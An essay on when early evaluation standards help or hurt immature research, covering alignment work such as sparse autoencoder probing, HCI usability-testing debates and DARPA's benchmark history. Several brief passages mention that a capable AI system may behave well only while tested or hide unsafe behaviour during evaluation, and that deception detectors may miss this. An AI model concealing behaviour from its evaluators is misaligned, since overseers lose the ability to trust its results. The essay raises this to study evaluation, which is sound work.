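# When Early Evaluation Standards Help or Hurt Immature Alignment Research

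## Evaluation standards and immature research agendas

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of it consists of young research agendas, which are linked sets of questions, methods and bets that a group develops over years. Reviewers, funders and research managers have to judge these agendas long before anyone knows how they will turn out. They use evaluation standards, the tests or criteria that research must meet before people will publish, fund, continue or believe it. A standard that separates good mature work from bad may be nearly useless for judging an idea in its second year.

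Suppose a reviewer receives a paper on a new alignment method, and a simple technique that statisticians have used for decades does better on every task in the paper. The researchers reply that they built the method for later, more capable AI systems, and that today's tasks are a poor test of its benefits. They may be right, but they would give the same reply if the method were worthless.

Something close to this happened with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite the activity inside a language model as a mixture of a few components from a very long list, in the hope that each component will match a concept a person can recognise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether these components help with probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property of a text off the model's internal activity.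 The test used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, and simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary classification methods does best on validation data. Adding sparse autoencoders to the options did not improve the practitioner's results on held-out data, even when training examples were few or the classes were imbalanced. With ample data, the practitioner chose the sparse autoencoder on 14 tasks and ended up slightly worse off. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression did about as well as sparse autoencoders on mislabelled data, and it usually did better when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

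Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this work by saying it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders were one result away from being useful or whether the field needed fundamentally different methods. Their experiments did not settle the question, because they could not rule out that sparse autoencoders help on other tasks. A reviewer can therefore have a careful, well-designed negative result and still not know what to recommend.

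Sparse autoencoders come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers hope to detect deception or bad goals inside a network before they show in its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp"), a branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer the network's computations piece by piece.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Proponents of debate hypothesize that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent has a strong incentive to expose it.

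Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It yields few experiments. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes many of the group's problems as attempts to find the right definitions.

### Gates and feedback

A test serves as a gate when failing it stops the work, and as feedback when the result informs the next step but does not decide whether the work continues. The same test can serve as either. A funder who cancels a sparse autoencoder project because of its results on the 113 tasks is using them as a gate. Kantamneni and colleagues used some of the tasks as feedback. They took three on which the method performed poorly on unfamiliar texts, had a language model rank the components by relevance, and dropped the ones that looked irrelevant. On two of the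 three, performance on the unfamiliar texts rose, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gains were small, but a developer can act on this kind of finding.

Peer review combines both uses in a single document. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, instructs its 2026 reviewers to recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons, and then to suggest improvements that need not affect the decision. It also says that failing to beat the best existing results is not by itself grounds for rejection, provided the paper convincingly demonstrates new and relevant knowledge. ICLR supplies two model reviews that treat similar complaints differently. In the favourable one, the reviewer asks for experiments in more settings and offers to raise the score if the authors clear up some doubts. In the unfavourable one, the reviewer gives missing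 experimental details and weak comparisons as reasons to reject, and separately lists improvements that did not affect the score.

Under these rules, the paper in the dilemma could be accepted despite losing to the simple technique, if readers learned something from the loss. A conference rejection does limited harm anyway because researchers can submit elsewhere, whereas the only funder in an area can end an agenda with a single rejection.

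### When a standard is premature

A standard is premature when agendas that would eventually succeed are about as likely to pass it as agendas that would not.

Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of success if it runs its full course, and 10% of agendas pass the test at this stage whether or not they would eventually succeed. A failure then leaves the chance at 20%, so a funder who stops the work because of it is in effect choosing at random. If instead 60% of future successes and only 10% of future failures pass, the result is useful, because a pass raises the chance to 60% and a failure lowers it to 10%.

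A test can also be much more informative when an agenda passes than when it fails. If an agenda has a 20% chance of success, and the test passes 10% of future successes and 1% of future failures, a pass raises that chance to about 71%, while a fail lowers it only to a little under 19%. Such a test is good for spotting an early winner but premature as a gate, because a gate is used to stop agendas that fail.

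How informative a test is doesn't depend on the agenda's age. Finding a mistake in a week-old proof is informative, while a twenty-year-old agenda can face a test that has nothing to do with its aims. Even within one study, some conditions can be more informative than others. Kantamneni and colleagues found it unsurprising that sparse autoencoders lost when data were plentiful and balanced, because a head start in recognising concepts helps little there. They expected the advantage to appear when data were scarce or corrupted, so the failure in those harder conditions counted against the method.

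Some people doubt that it counts for much even then. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside the model and are then compared with methods that skip that work, so the field keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. This is a worry about construct validity, or how well a test measures what people say it measures. The worry has some force, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so a claim to have found them is hard to check directly. Researchers had mostly relied on scores such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity, which can improve without anyone understanding the model better. Kantamneni and colleagues turned to probing because it was harder to fake.

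Anyone who uses a test to decide whether research should continue can stop work that would have succeeded or continue work that won't. Raising the bar makes the first error more common and the second less common, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a more informative test. The second error is easier to notice, because an agenda that drags on produces a series of disappointing papers. When a funder stops an agenda that would have worked, there is usually no visible evidence of the mistake, so the funder can easily overestimate how well the test works.

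Feedback postpones the decision about a research agenda while the work continues to use money and people's time. It does not require anyone to believe the results, because an idea can deserve more work even if no one should rely on it yet.

### Research before a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", and part of the argument about standards depends on that term. It goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's work on light, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers also measure the quality of new solutions against it. A pre-paradigmatic field has no agreed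 problems, methods or criteria of success. Its schools differ over which facts need explaining, and each writer starts again from the foundations.

Kuhn's best example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One school thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Its theory did not explain the known facts of attraction and repulsion well, and a rival could reasonably have treated those facts as the obvious test. But the fluid idea led several of its adherents to try to collect electricity in a bottle, and in the 1740s their attempts produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than any other argument to persuade the field to accept his version of the fluid theory, although he still could not explain why two negatively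 charged bodies repel each other. An evaluation standard that required a full account of attraction and repulsion would have excluded the school whose approach the field eventually adopted.

This story is easy to overgeneralize because Kuhn follows the schools that succeeded and does not count those that failed similar tests and deserved to. He is also harsh about research without guidance. He calls the natural histories of the seventeenth century, which mixed facts that later proved revealing with reports on the warmth of dung heaps, "a morass".

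Dovetail describes agent foundations, and alignment in general, as pre-paradigmatic, though it adds that people broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, makes a similar case for mechanistic interpretability, using a thought experiment from neuroscience. Engineers understand a microprocessor at every level, yet someone who studied one by knocking out parts and watching what broke would not recover its design. Tan argues that without better concepts, experiments of this kind on neural networks are not very useful either. He also reads Kuhn as holding that research before a paradigm is mostly random fact-gathering. Kuhn's own view is a bit weaker, since he credits the early schools with significant contributions, and the Leyden jar came from people with a definite theory.

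Sharkey (2025) takes the opposite view in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argues that mechanistic interpretability took almost its whole outlook from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. The field got from them the idea that networks represent things and spread those representations over many units. It also got the method of finding the input that excites a unit most, which neuroscientists were using on brain cells in 1959. Its standards for what counts as a contribution are similar too. Finding a unit in an artificial network that responds to Donald Trump counts as a contribution to interpretability, just as finding a cell in a human brain that responds to Jennifer Aniston does in neuroscience.

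Sharkey also describes how those standards changed. Until about 2021, many machine-learning researchers doubted that deep networks had any intelligible structure, so simply documenting some was a legitimate contribution. Since 2022 the field has centred on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and by his account it entered a crisis in 2025, partly because of mixed results on practical tasks.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that some of the parallels are weak, since every science increases and decreases things to see what happens. Sharkey conceded that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. When another commenter, Adam Shai, asked what researchers should do differently depending on whether the field is pre-paradigmatic, Sharkey said he was not sure it made much difference to what they should do.

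Adam Shimi, who has written about the methods of alignment research, is less concerned with whether alignment has a paradigm than with the wish to give it one quickly. He sees two ways researchers could try to do this. They could organise everything around one deep abstraction, such as agency, and hope that it leads to a solution. But paradigms in other sciences have taken decades or centuries to reach the questions that later mattered, and alignment may not have decades. Or they could define "AI" and "well-behaved" now and make everyone work within those assumptions, which would produce well-defined problems, but quite possibly the wrong ones. Shimi would rather have several paradigms at once, with some people still working on the definitions. Readers objected that they knew of nobody pushing for a single paradigm, and Shimi admitted that he had met the position only in private conversation.

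His warning still applies to standards, whatever one thinks of the label. If a paradigm determines what counts as good work, then a funder who judges every agenda by one school's standards has chosen that school, perhaps without noticing. The choice may be right, but the funder needs to justify it. A group that tries to escape criticism by replying "we are pre-paradigmatic" needs to justify that reply too.

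### Why alignment is a hard case

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems so capable that people could no longer correct them. Those systems do not exist yet, so researchers test methods on today's models, or reason about the methods mathematically, and then argue that the conclusions carry over. How far they carry over is one of the field's deepest disagreements. Some expect a method that works on the strongest current models to mostly work on their successors. Others think success now means little, because a more capable system may behave well only while someone is testing it. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether it is premature to use the same experiment as a standard, and no result from current models will fully settle the question.

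Alignment researchers may also have little time. Kuhn called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous", but researchers studying electricity could take their time. If very capable systems arrive within a few years, an agenda that funders wrongly stop today may never be reconsidered, and the years researchers spend on a hopeless one are lost to other work. Both errors do more harm when time is short, so a general preference for leniency or strictness does not help much.

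The strongest reason for strict standards is the harm a false assurance can do. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI research sets out to show what a system can do, whereas alignment has to show what a system will not do, even under pressure. The 0.1% of cases that went wrong therefore matter more than a score of 99.9%. And since a model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, a pass may itself be a result of that concealment. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and had only one coder, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such checks is only about 28%.

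For exploratory work, Navaie asks researchers at minimum to label conjectures as conjectures, record what they are unsure about, and disclose conflicts of interest. An early idea can meet all of these conditions even if it performs worse than every baseline. Navaie wants far stricter rules for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, and the strictest for claims used to justify releasing a system.

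## How early usability tests can reject good designs

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, argued about early evaluation long before alignment researchers did. They usually evaluated designs with usability tests, in which people try out an interface. By 2008, most researchers who submitted a new design to CHI, the field's main conference, believed it was unlikely to be accepted without an evaluation of this kind. That year, Saul Greenberg of the University of Calgary and Bill Buxton of Microsoft Research argued there that the requirement could kill good ideas. Parts of their argument are persuasive, but much of the evidence is anecdotal.

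### What a usability test measures

In a typical usability test, people carry out set tasks while an observer records how well they do. MIT's *6.813/831 User Interface Design & Implementation*, a set of course notes, breaks usability into three things an experimenter can measure: how easy the interface is to learn, how fast people are once they have learned it, and how rarely they make errors they can't easily undo. To compare two interfaces, such as the Mac and Windows menu bars, the experimenter measures both on the same tasks with the same kind of user, and the result holds for those tasks and users.

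In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (2008), Greenberg and Buxton objected to people running usability tests by rule, whatever the question and however early the design. They had run such tests for decades and thought they were the right choice more often than not. Product teams use the tests as feedback, to find "usability bugs" to fix, and as a gate, when a product must reach a set speed or error rate to be accepted.

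They also pointed out that an interface can be usable without being useful. Early airline reservation sites were very hard to use, but people used them heavily because they were useful, and competition later made them easier to use. Many products that are pleasant and easy to use never sell. Evaluators can assess usefulness only indirectly, by finding out which tasks already matter to people and testing those. That works badly for a design meant to let people do something they don't do yet.

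### Why a promising design can do badly

Designers make sketches to explore ideas and prototypes to check them. A sketch can be a video or even a running program, as long as it is rough and one of many. A prototype approximates the finished product. When a sketch is a running program, it looks like a prototype, so evaluators tend to test it as one and find gaps the designer has not yet filled. Good and bad ideas both have such gaps at this stage, so finding them does little to show whether the idea is good.

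The common test methods also look for faults. Evaluators who listen to users think aloud, or who check an interface against a list of design principles, produce a list of problems but no list of benefits to weigh against them, which a fair decision would need. Greenberg and Buxton suspect that some buggy early designs have the most potential, but admit that nobody can tell which ones.

Academic researchers usually test a new design in a controlled experiment against an established technique that other designers have spent years improving. In *Academic HCI over-emphasizes evaluation*, Matuschak relays a related point from the designer Bret Victor that research systems are often so unpolished that building the same idea well would change the results by more than the measurement noise. In those cases, the experiment mostly compares how well the two designs were built.

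A usability test can narrow the range of designs a team considers even when nobody uses it to decide which designs go ahead. HCI courses teach a cycle of designing, building, testing and redesigning. A team that tests its first idea gets a list of faults, fixes them and tests again, ending up with a polished version of whatever it started with. Greenberg and Buxton call this getting the design right at the expense of getting the right design. They liken it to climbing the nearest hill when there may be a higher one elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers can do the same when they compete on a benchmark. Greenberg and Buxton included themselves in the criticism, since Buxton had co-written one of the first papers to recommend the cycle and Greenberg had taught it.

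The favoured method can also influence what people study. Greenberg and Buxton drew on Louise Barkhuus and Jennifer Rode's analysis of 24 years of CHI papers. In the recent papers, about 70% of evaluations were quantitative usability studies and about 25% were qualitative. Almost every accepted paper included some evaluation, but papers about evaluation methods had nearly disappeared. Greenberg and Buxton concluded that researchers were picking a method that reviewers liked and then finding a problem to fit it. Colleagues had often told them that a paper without a quantitative study had little chance of acceptance.

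The counts of accepted papers are consistent with that explanation, but they would look the same if quantitative studies suited most of the questions people wanted to ask. They also leave out the papers that reviewers rejected.

### Sketchpad, NLS and Memex

Greenberg and Buxton use historical examples to argue that early usability tests would have misjudged important work. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, a machine for following links between microfilm records. He never built it, but the idea inspired hypertext and eventually the World Wide Web. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad (1963) let people draw on a screen with a light pen, buttons, switches and knobs, and it became perhaps the most influential system in computer graphics. Douglas Engelbart's NLS, which he demonstrated in 1968, shaped graphical interfaces and collaborative software.

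Nobody evaluated Sketchpad, and Greenberg and Buxton think it would probably have done poorly because its controls were complicated and its display was bad. They think tests of Engelbart's and Bush's designs would have used the wrong people and the wrong tasks. Engelbart had highly trained office workers in mind, and Bush did not foresee online shopping or social networks.

Greenberg and Buxton chose these three examples knowing that the designs had succeeded, so the examples have the same weakness as Kuhn's story of the Leyden jar. They don't show how often bad ideas would have failed the same test. Even for the good ideas, the result is a guess because no one ran the test, and no usability test stopped any of the three.

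The paper's closest example of a real early test is Guglielmo Marconi's 1901 attempt to send a radio signal across the Atlantic. He needed balloons to lift the antenna, and he heard three faint clicks that many scientists attributed to atmospheric noise. The sceptics' objection was reasonable, but they were wrong about radio. However, this is another story that people tell because the technology worked.

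The examples do support the narrower point that readers of a bad test result for Sketchpad in 1963 would have learned a lot about the knobs and the display, but not much about whether people would want to draw on computers. A list of designs that reviewers rejected after poor tests, and what happened to each idea over the next twenty years, would be better evidence for the wider claim, but Greenberg and Buxton do not offer one.

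### Weak evidence for published designs

In the other half of the paper, Greenberg and Buxton seem to argue in the opposite direction. They say that many of the evaluations CHI publishes are weak science. A researcher with a new technique usually tests it in a situation that suits it, often without realising, and shows that it beats the old technique there. They call this an "existence proof", since it shows only that at least one favourable case exists. It would be surprising if a researcher could not find one. A stronger experiment would look for conditions in which the technique fails.

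Other researchers could run those stronger experiments later, but they had little reason to because CHI reviewers tended to dismiss replications as "done before". Greenberg and Buxton noticed that reviewers were harsher when the technology was unfamiliar. A reviewer who knows menus well can see why a small difference between two menus matters, but may think that any two studies of a large touch surface are the same.

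Ellis and Dix (2006) found similar weaknesses in research on information visualisation, which aims to display data in ways that help people understand it. Fewer than 20% of the authors in their sample of the literature reported a user evaluation. Of the 12 user studies they examined, they judged only two successful. Two seemed flawed, two had results that may have been a foregone conclusion, five had problems but still produced something useful, and one was an interesting informal study of a single user. These were Ellis and Dix's own judgements of a small set of studies.

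*What Do We Actually Learn from Evaluations in the "Heroic Era" of Visualization?* (Correll, 2020) uses a thought experiment to show how a field can miss its own failures. A laboratory builds a visualisation system for cancer researchers, who use it to find a cure. Later the laboratory's students discover that the crucial pattern would have shown up sooner in an Excel table. The researchers had been about to try Excel when the visualisation experts arrived, so the new system may have delayed the cure by months. In practice hardly anyone would find this out, because visualisation researchers almost never test against what Correll calls "placebos".

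Correll also distinguishes whether a system is good from whether other researchers can learn from it. If any student with a textbook would have designed the same system, its success teaches the field very little. A careful team that follows all the accepted advice and still gets a bad result may have found something important. He does not claim to know how often such cases occur.

So the same conference could be too strict with new ideas and too lax about claims. Its reviewers wanted a favourable comparison with an established technique, which is much easier to get for a polished variation on something familiar than for a rough version of something new. Making the standard stricter or looser would ease one of these problems and worsen the other.

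### The dispute over evaluation

In 2003 Henry Lieberman, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote *The Tyranny of Evaluation*, which Kristensson's *Tyranny of evaluation* describes as an attack on rejecting groundbreaking systems solely because they lack empirical evidence. Lieberman recalled Galileo's experiments with falling balls and objected that "people aren't balls". But he ran user tests himself. Cockton's *Make Evaluation Poverty History* (2007) quotes a passage in which he says that they can teach a designer a lot but are too chancy to depend on or insist on.

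Shumin Zhai of IBM replied that without evaluation HCI would become a "faith-based" enterprise. He granted that experiments were burdensome and limited and might not always seem worth the effort, but he thought them better than taking an inventor's word. His title adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, calling evaluation the worst form of HCI research except for all the others.

Both men thought the existing tests were poor but had some value, though their language suggests less agreement. They differed over what a reviewer should do when a poor test is the only one available. Zhai's answer is right if the test carries some information and the reviewer weights it accordingly. It is less convincing when a reviewer rejects a paper because its result is mostly noise or because it has no result.

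Gilbert Cockton, who studied evaluation methods, thought both sides had accepted too narrow a choice. He argued that evaluators should test whether a design achieves its purpose, and he blamed designers for seldom saying what the purpose was. Without a stated purpose, evaluators measure whatever experimental psychologists know how to measure. He proposed mapping a product's features to their consequences for the user, and those consequences to things the user values. In his example of a van-hire website, one feature is photographs of vans beside possible loads, one consequence is hiring a van that fits, and one value is confidence. Evaluators would then check whether the links hold.

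Cockton also thought that controlled experiments suit people who are optimising a design they already understand, as when Amazon shows two versions of a page to different visitors. He called such experiments premature for inventors and artists, who don't yet know what matters. His own proposal had problems too. He conceded that purposes change as a design develops and that few designers can readily state theirs, and he had tried little of the programme himself.

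Dan Olsen's *Evaluating User Interface Systems Research* (2007) is about toolkits and software frameworks for building interfaces. Olsen described a "usability trap" in evaluating them. Usability tests work best when people need little training, when there is a standard task to compare, and when they can finish it within an hour or two, but new toolkits often meet none of these conditions. He suggested that reviewers ask instead whether the problem is important, whether anyone has solved it before, how widely the solution applies, whether it lets designers try alternatives faster, and whether it works at a realistic scale. Reviewers can ask most of these questions about a rough system. However, the questions also leave more room for persuasive authors, because claiming importance is far easier than winning a controlled comparison.

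Olsen, Bonnie John and Tom Rodden were the commentators when Greenberg and Buxton presented their paper. According to an attendee's account, *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008), people politely disagreed about the counts of paper types. Someone observed that the pressure to publish leaves researchers, especially students, no time to follow a risky innovation for years. Others noted that sister conferences regularly accepted design work without user tests. Greenberg told the audience that, as the reviewers, they could simply start reviewing differently. The attendee doubted that they could do it well, because most were academics and few had designed products under commercial constraints.

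### Critique as an alternative to testing

Greenberg and Buxton wanted reviewers to borrow the design critique, or "crit", from architecture and industrial design. In a crit, a designer presents unfinished work to a group of senior and junior colleagues and explains how it came to look as it does. The colleagues say what they like and dislike, challenge the assumptions behind the work and suggest changes. For a paper on an early design, Greenberg and Buxton would ask the authors to explain at least their choices, the alternatives they considered, what they learned and what problems they expect.

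One worry is that critics will just express their tastes. *Epistemology and Design* (2008) recounts a reviewer asking what would prevent "anything-goes-subjectivism" if judgements were not objective, which its author found naive and dismissive of the humanities. Greenberg and Buxton give a more useful answer, taken from Adrian Snodgrass and Richard Coyne's work on architecture. Design students absorb shared, unwritten standards from their first crit onwards, and these limit what an experienced critic can say.

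That answer works for architecture, which has an established community of critics, but less well for a pre-paradigmatic field, where critics may have only the standards of their own school.

### Testing several designs at once

Experiments can test some of the advice about early design. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues made three paper mock-ups of a controller for home heating and cooling. All three had the same functions, but one used dials, one used drop-down lists and one used timelines with sliders. Three groups of 12 people each tried a different design, and a fourth group of 12 tried all three. Everyone performed the same four tasks, such as setting a programme for weekends, while a researcher simulated the computer by swapping cards. The participants then rated the designs they had tried on ten-point scales.

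| Design | Average rating when seen alone | Average rating when seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The drops for the dials and the timelines were statistically significant, and the drop for the lists narrowly missed significance. In the half of the recordings that the researchers analysed in detail, people made less than half as many positive comments about a design when they had seen the others. Three of the 12 people who saw all three designs rejected one, compared with none of the 36 who saw only one, although those who saw three had more designs to reject. People who saw alternatives did not offer more substantial suggestions, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

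These results complicate the claim that early tests reject good ideas. People tend to rate a design generously when they see it by itself, perhaps because they don't want to disappoint the person running the test. A team relying on such tests would be more likely to keep a mediocre idea than to drop a good one. The danger to a new idea may come when people compare it with a rival. The dials were rated highest when people saw the designs separately, but the drop-down lists were rated highest when they saw all three. Tohidi and colleagues thought the lists were the most familiar of the designs and arguably the least appropriate. The gap and the groups were both small, so this is only weak evidence that side-by-side comparison favours familiar designs.

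Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, studied how the timing of feedback affects designers' work. They asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make a web advertisement for a student-run design magazine. Everyone made five trial versions and a final one, with the same amount of working time and feedback. Seventeen people received comments after each trial version. The other 16 made three versions before receiving any comments, then two more, and then the final advertisement. The researchers ran all 33 final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days.

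Advertisements from the group who worked in parallel drew 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the group who worked in series. Magazine editors and advertising professionals, who did not know which group had made each advertisement, gave the parallel group's work an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the series group's 21.7. Raters also found more variety among each parallel designer's versions. Eight of the 17 people who worked in series described the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did. Both groups received comments from the same list, so much of this difference probably came from when people heard them.

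The study is small, and its two measures of quality, click rates and expert ratings, barely agreed. The advertisement with the fourth-best click rate did not mention the magazine, and the experts ranked it 32nd out of 33. The variety of a person's versions did not predict either measure, which makes it harder to say that parallel work helped because people explored more widely. Dow and colleagues suggest two other explanations: comparing comments side by side teaches people more, and having several designs makes criticism of any one easier to take.

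A follow-up with 30 new participants provides some evidence that critique helps. Advertisements drew 203 clicks from about 49,400 showings when their makers had received comments chosen for their work, 179 from a similar number when they had received no comments, and 157 when they had received random comments. Random comments may therefore have been worse for clicks than no comments. The experts also preferred the work that followed well-chosen comments, but they rated the random group slightly above the group without comments.

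### Whether CHI's norms changed

HCI researchers now use a wider range of methods, but they still seem to be expected to evaluate their systems. *Keeping Score* (2025) estimates that about one in six CHI papers cites Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's work on thematic analysis, a way of finding patterns in interviews and other qualitative material. That suggests a shift away from the quantitative studies that Barkhuus and Rode described as dominant. But researchers who interview users about a new system are still evaluating it, and the citations don't show that reviewers have become more willing to accept a system without a study.

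*That's Not Good Science!* (2024) complains that HCI courses and publication venues still favour summative evaluation, which asks how well a design performs, over formative evaluation, which helps people improve it. Toolkit researchers have more options. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) describes a review of toolkit papers from leading HCI venues that found four approaches: demonstrating what a toolkit makes possible, studying its users, measuring its technical performance and checking it against design guidelines. The reviewers advised choosing among them based on a paper's claims, which is close to what Greenberg and Buxton recommended.

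The dispute continues in two 2026 papers. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* says that usability tests and short lab studies are often insufficient for adaptive, open-ended systems. *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper*, written for the interface conference UIST, cites Greenberg and Buxton again.

### How far the analogy with alignment goes

Several of these problems apply to alignment almost unchanged. The first working version of an interpretability method is often a sketch, but it may be compared with a method as refined as logistic regression. Today's models may be as poor a test of it as the office tasks of 1945 would have been of the Memex. Alignment researchers can also choose questions to fit a measurement that reviewers trust.

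The analogy is weaker once reviewers have made a mistake. If CHI's reviewers rejected a good interface, a company could still build it. Greenberg and Buxton complained that many of the most successful interfaces came from outside the CHI community. A clumsy but useful product can find a few customers who need it, then improve. An alignment method meant for future systems may have no such customers, so it depends much more on the judgement of a few funders and reviewers.

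If reviewers accept a bad interface, its users will usually find out, because they get lost or make mistakes, and they complain or stop using it. A bad safety method may produce no complaints. If a company's deception detector finds no deception in a model, the company can't tell from that result whether the model is honest or the detector doesn't work. Correll's comparison with eighteenth-century medicine fits this case better than usability does. Doctors bled their patients for decades and could go on believing it helped because some patients recovered anyway.

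Greenberg and Buxton were willing to accept an existence proof, meaning a single favourable case, for a really novel interface. For a new way of detecting deception, one such case could be a good reason to fund another year of work, but it would be a poor reason to release a model that the detector had cleared.

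## How shared benchmarks rescued AI research and narrowed it

HCI's evaluation standard spread too gradually for anyone to compare the field before and after, but AI research changed its standard more abruptly. In 1987 the field's main American funder began to judge some of its projects by benchmark, a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare methods. Most of the field followed over the next two decades. Benchmarks gave AI researchers a way to settle arguments that had gone on for thirty years. They also made it harder to pursue methods that did not score well yet, including neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems.

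*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes AI's adoption of shared benchmarks as a move from organic to formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, researchers read, cite, build on or ignore each other's work. They weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, and reach agreement slowly. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or two qualities it can measure, and everyone gets a quick, clear answer. Most sciences use both, but they use formal evaluation mainly for applied work such as clinical trials.

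Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who introduced the first AI contests, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues for five approaches to AI. The papers date from 1993 to 2018, so the counts can show the field narrowing but not what happened when the contests began. The evidence for the earlier period comes from documents and the memories of participants, some of whom ran or won the contests.

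### Thirty years without a common test

The founders of AI met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and soon led rival schools. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason in formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. The schools disagreed about what intelligence was, so one school's success gave the others little reason to change their minds.

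Researchers also had few good experiments. Their computers were so weak that they worked on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a simulated world of blocks. The number of possibilities to consider can grow exponentially with the size of a problem, so a method that solved a toy problem could be useless on larger ones. Researchers made big claims anyway. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

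The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), did little to check such claims. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars). By the 1980s many of its programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. Grant holders avoided embarrassing each other in front of the managers, who therefore relied on body language and whether a talk held the audience's attention. Some researchers knew so little about the military that agency staff wrote the military justifications for their proposals.

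Neural network research suffered badly in this period, long before benchmarks could have been the cause. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved the simplest networks could not solve certain easy problems and dismissed most writing on the subject as scientifically worthless. Interest collapsed until the 1980s. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to networks with extra "hidden" layers between input and output, and in 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised a way of training those. A correct result about the networks of the time had persuaded people to give up on later ones too.

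Computational linguists had similar troubles. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Kenneth Church recalls that reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. Each grant proposal promised more than the last, so researchers kept declaring the previous problems solved. When Church was working on a program to label words by part of speech in the late 1980s, colleagues told him that this problem was already solved, along with everything else in grammar. He was nervous about presenting such a modest project, but the audience was pleased to see something that worked.

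Funding for AI ran out in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists. These systems worked on narrow tasks but made absurd errors outside them. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule saying that men don't get it. Startups closed, and researchers avoided the term "AI" when applying for funding.

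### The Common Task Framework

Speech recognition had lost most of its support earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an influential executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. American funders made one more attempt in the early 1970s but otherwise mostly stayed away until the mid-1980s. When the DARPA manager Allen Sears wanted to try again in 1985, he had a small budget and needed to show what the money achieved. His approach became known as the Common Task Framework. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, a large American science meeting, it began as a way to guard against fraud.

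The framework combines a shared task, shared training data, held-out test data and automatic scoring. In speech recognition, the task was to transcribe recordings. DARPA chose it, so a team could not pick a problem that suited its own method, a practice Greenberg and Buxton criticized among HCI researchers. People who disagreed about the nature of language could now find out whose program got more words right. The drawback was that DARPA also decided which problems mattered.

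When every team trains on the same recordings, a losing team can't say that the winner had better ones. Shared training data also let small groups compete even if they couldn't afford to collect and label speech themselves, which is slow and expensive. The abstract from AAAS suggests that lower barriers to entry may be one of the method's most important effects.

The organisers kept the test recordings back until the contest, so a program would do badly if it had only memorised its examples or if its designers had adjusted it by hand until a demonstration worked. Toy problems had offered no such protection, because researchers chose what to show.

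A computer scored each system by counting the words it got right, so a hostile reviewer could not affect the result, and researchers could score a new version quickly and try again. The count was crude because it treated every word as equally important. DARPA also required the teams to share their methods, so the losers could learn from the winner.

Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on rules about language. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states that produce sounds with different probabilities. The model learns those probabilities from recordings. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The result could have been luck, so DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the hidden Markov model won easily.

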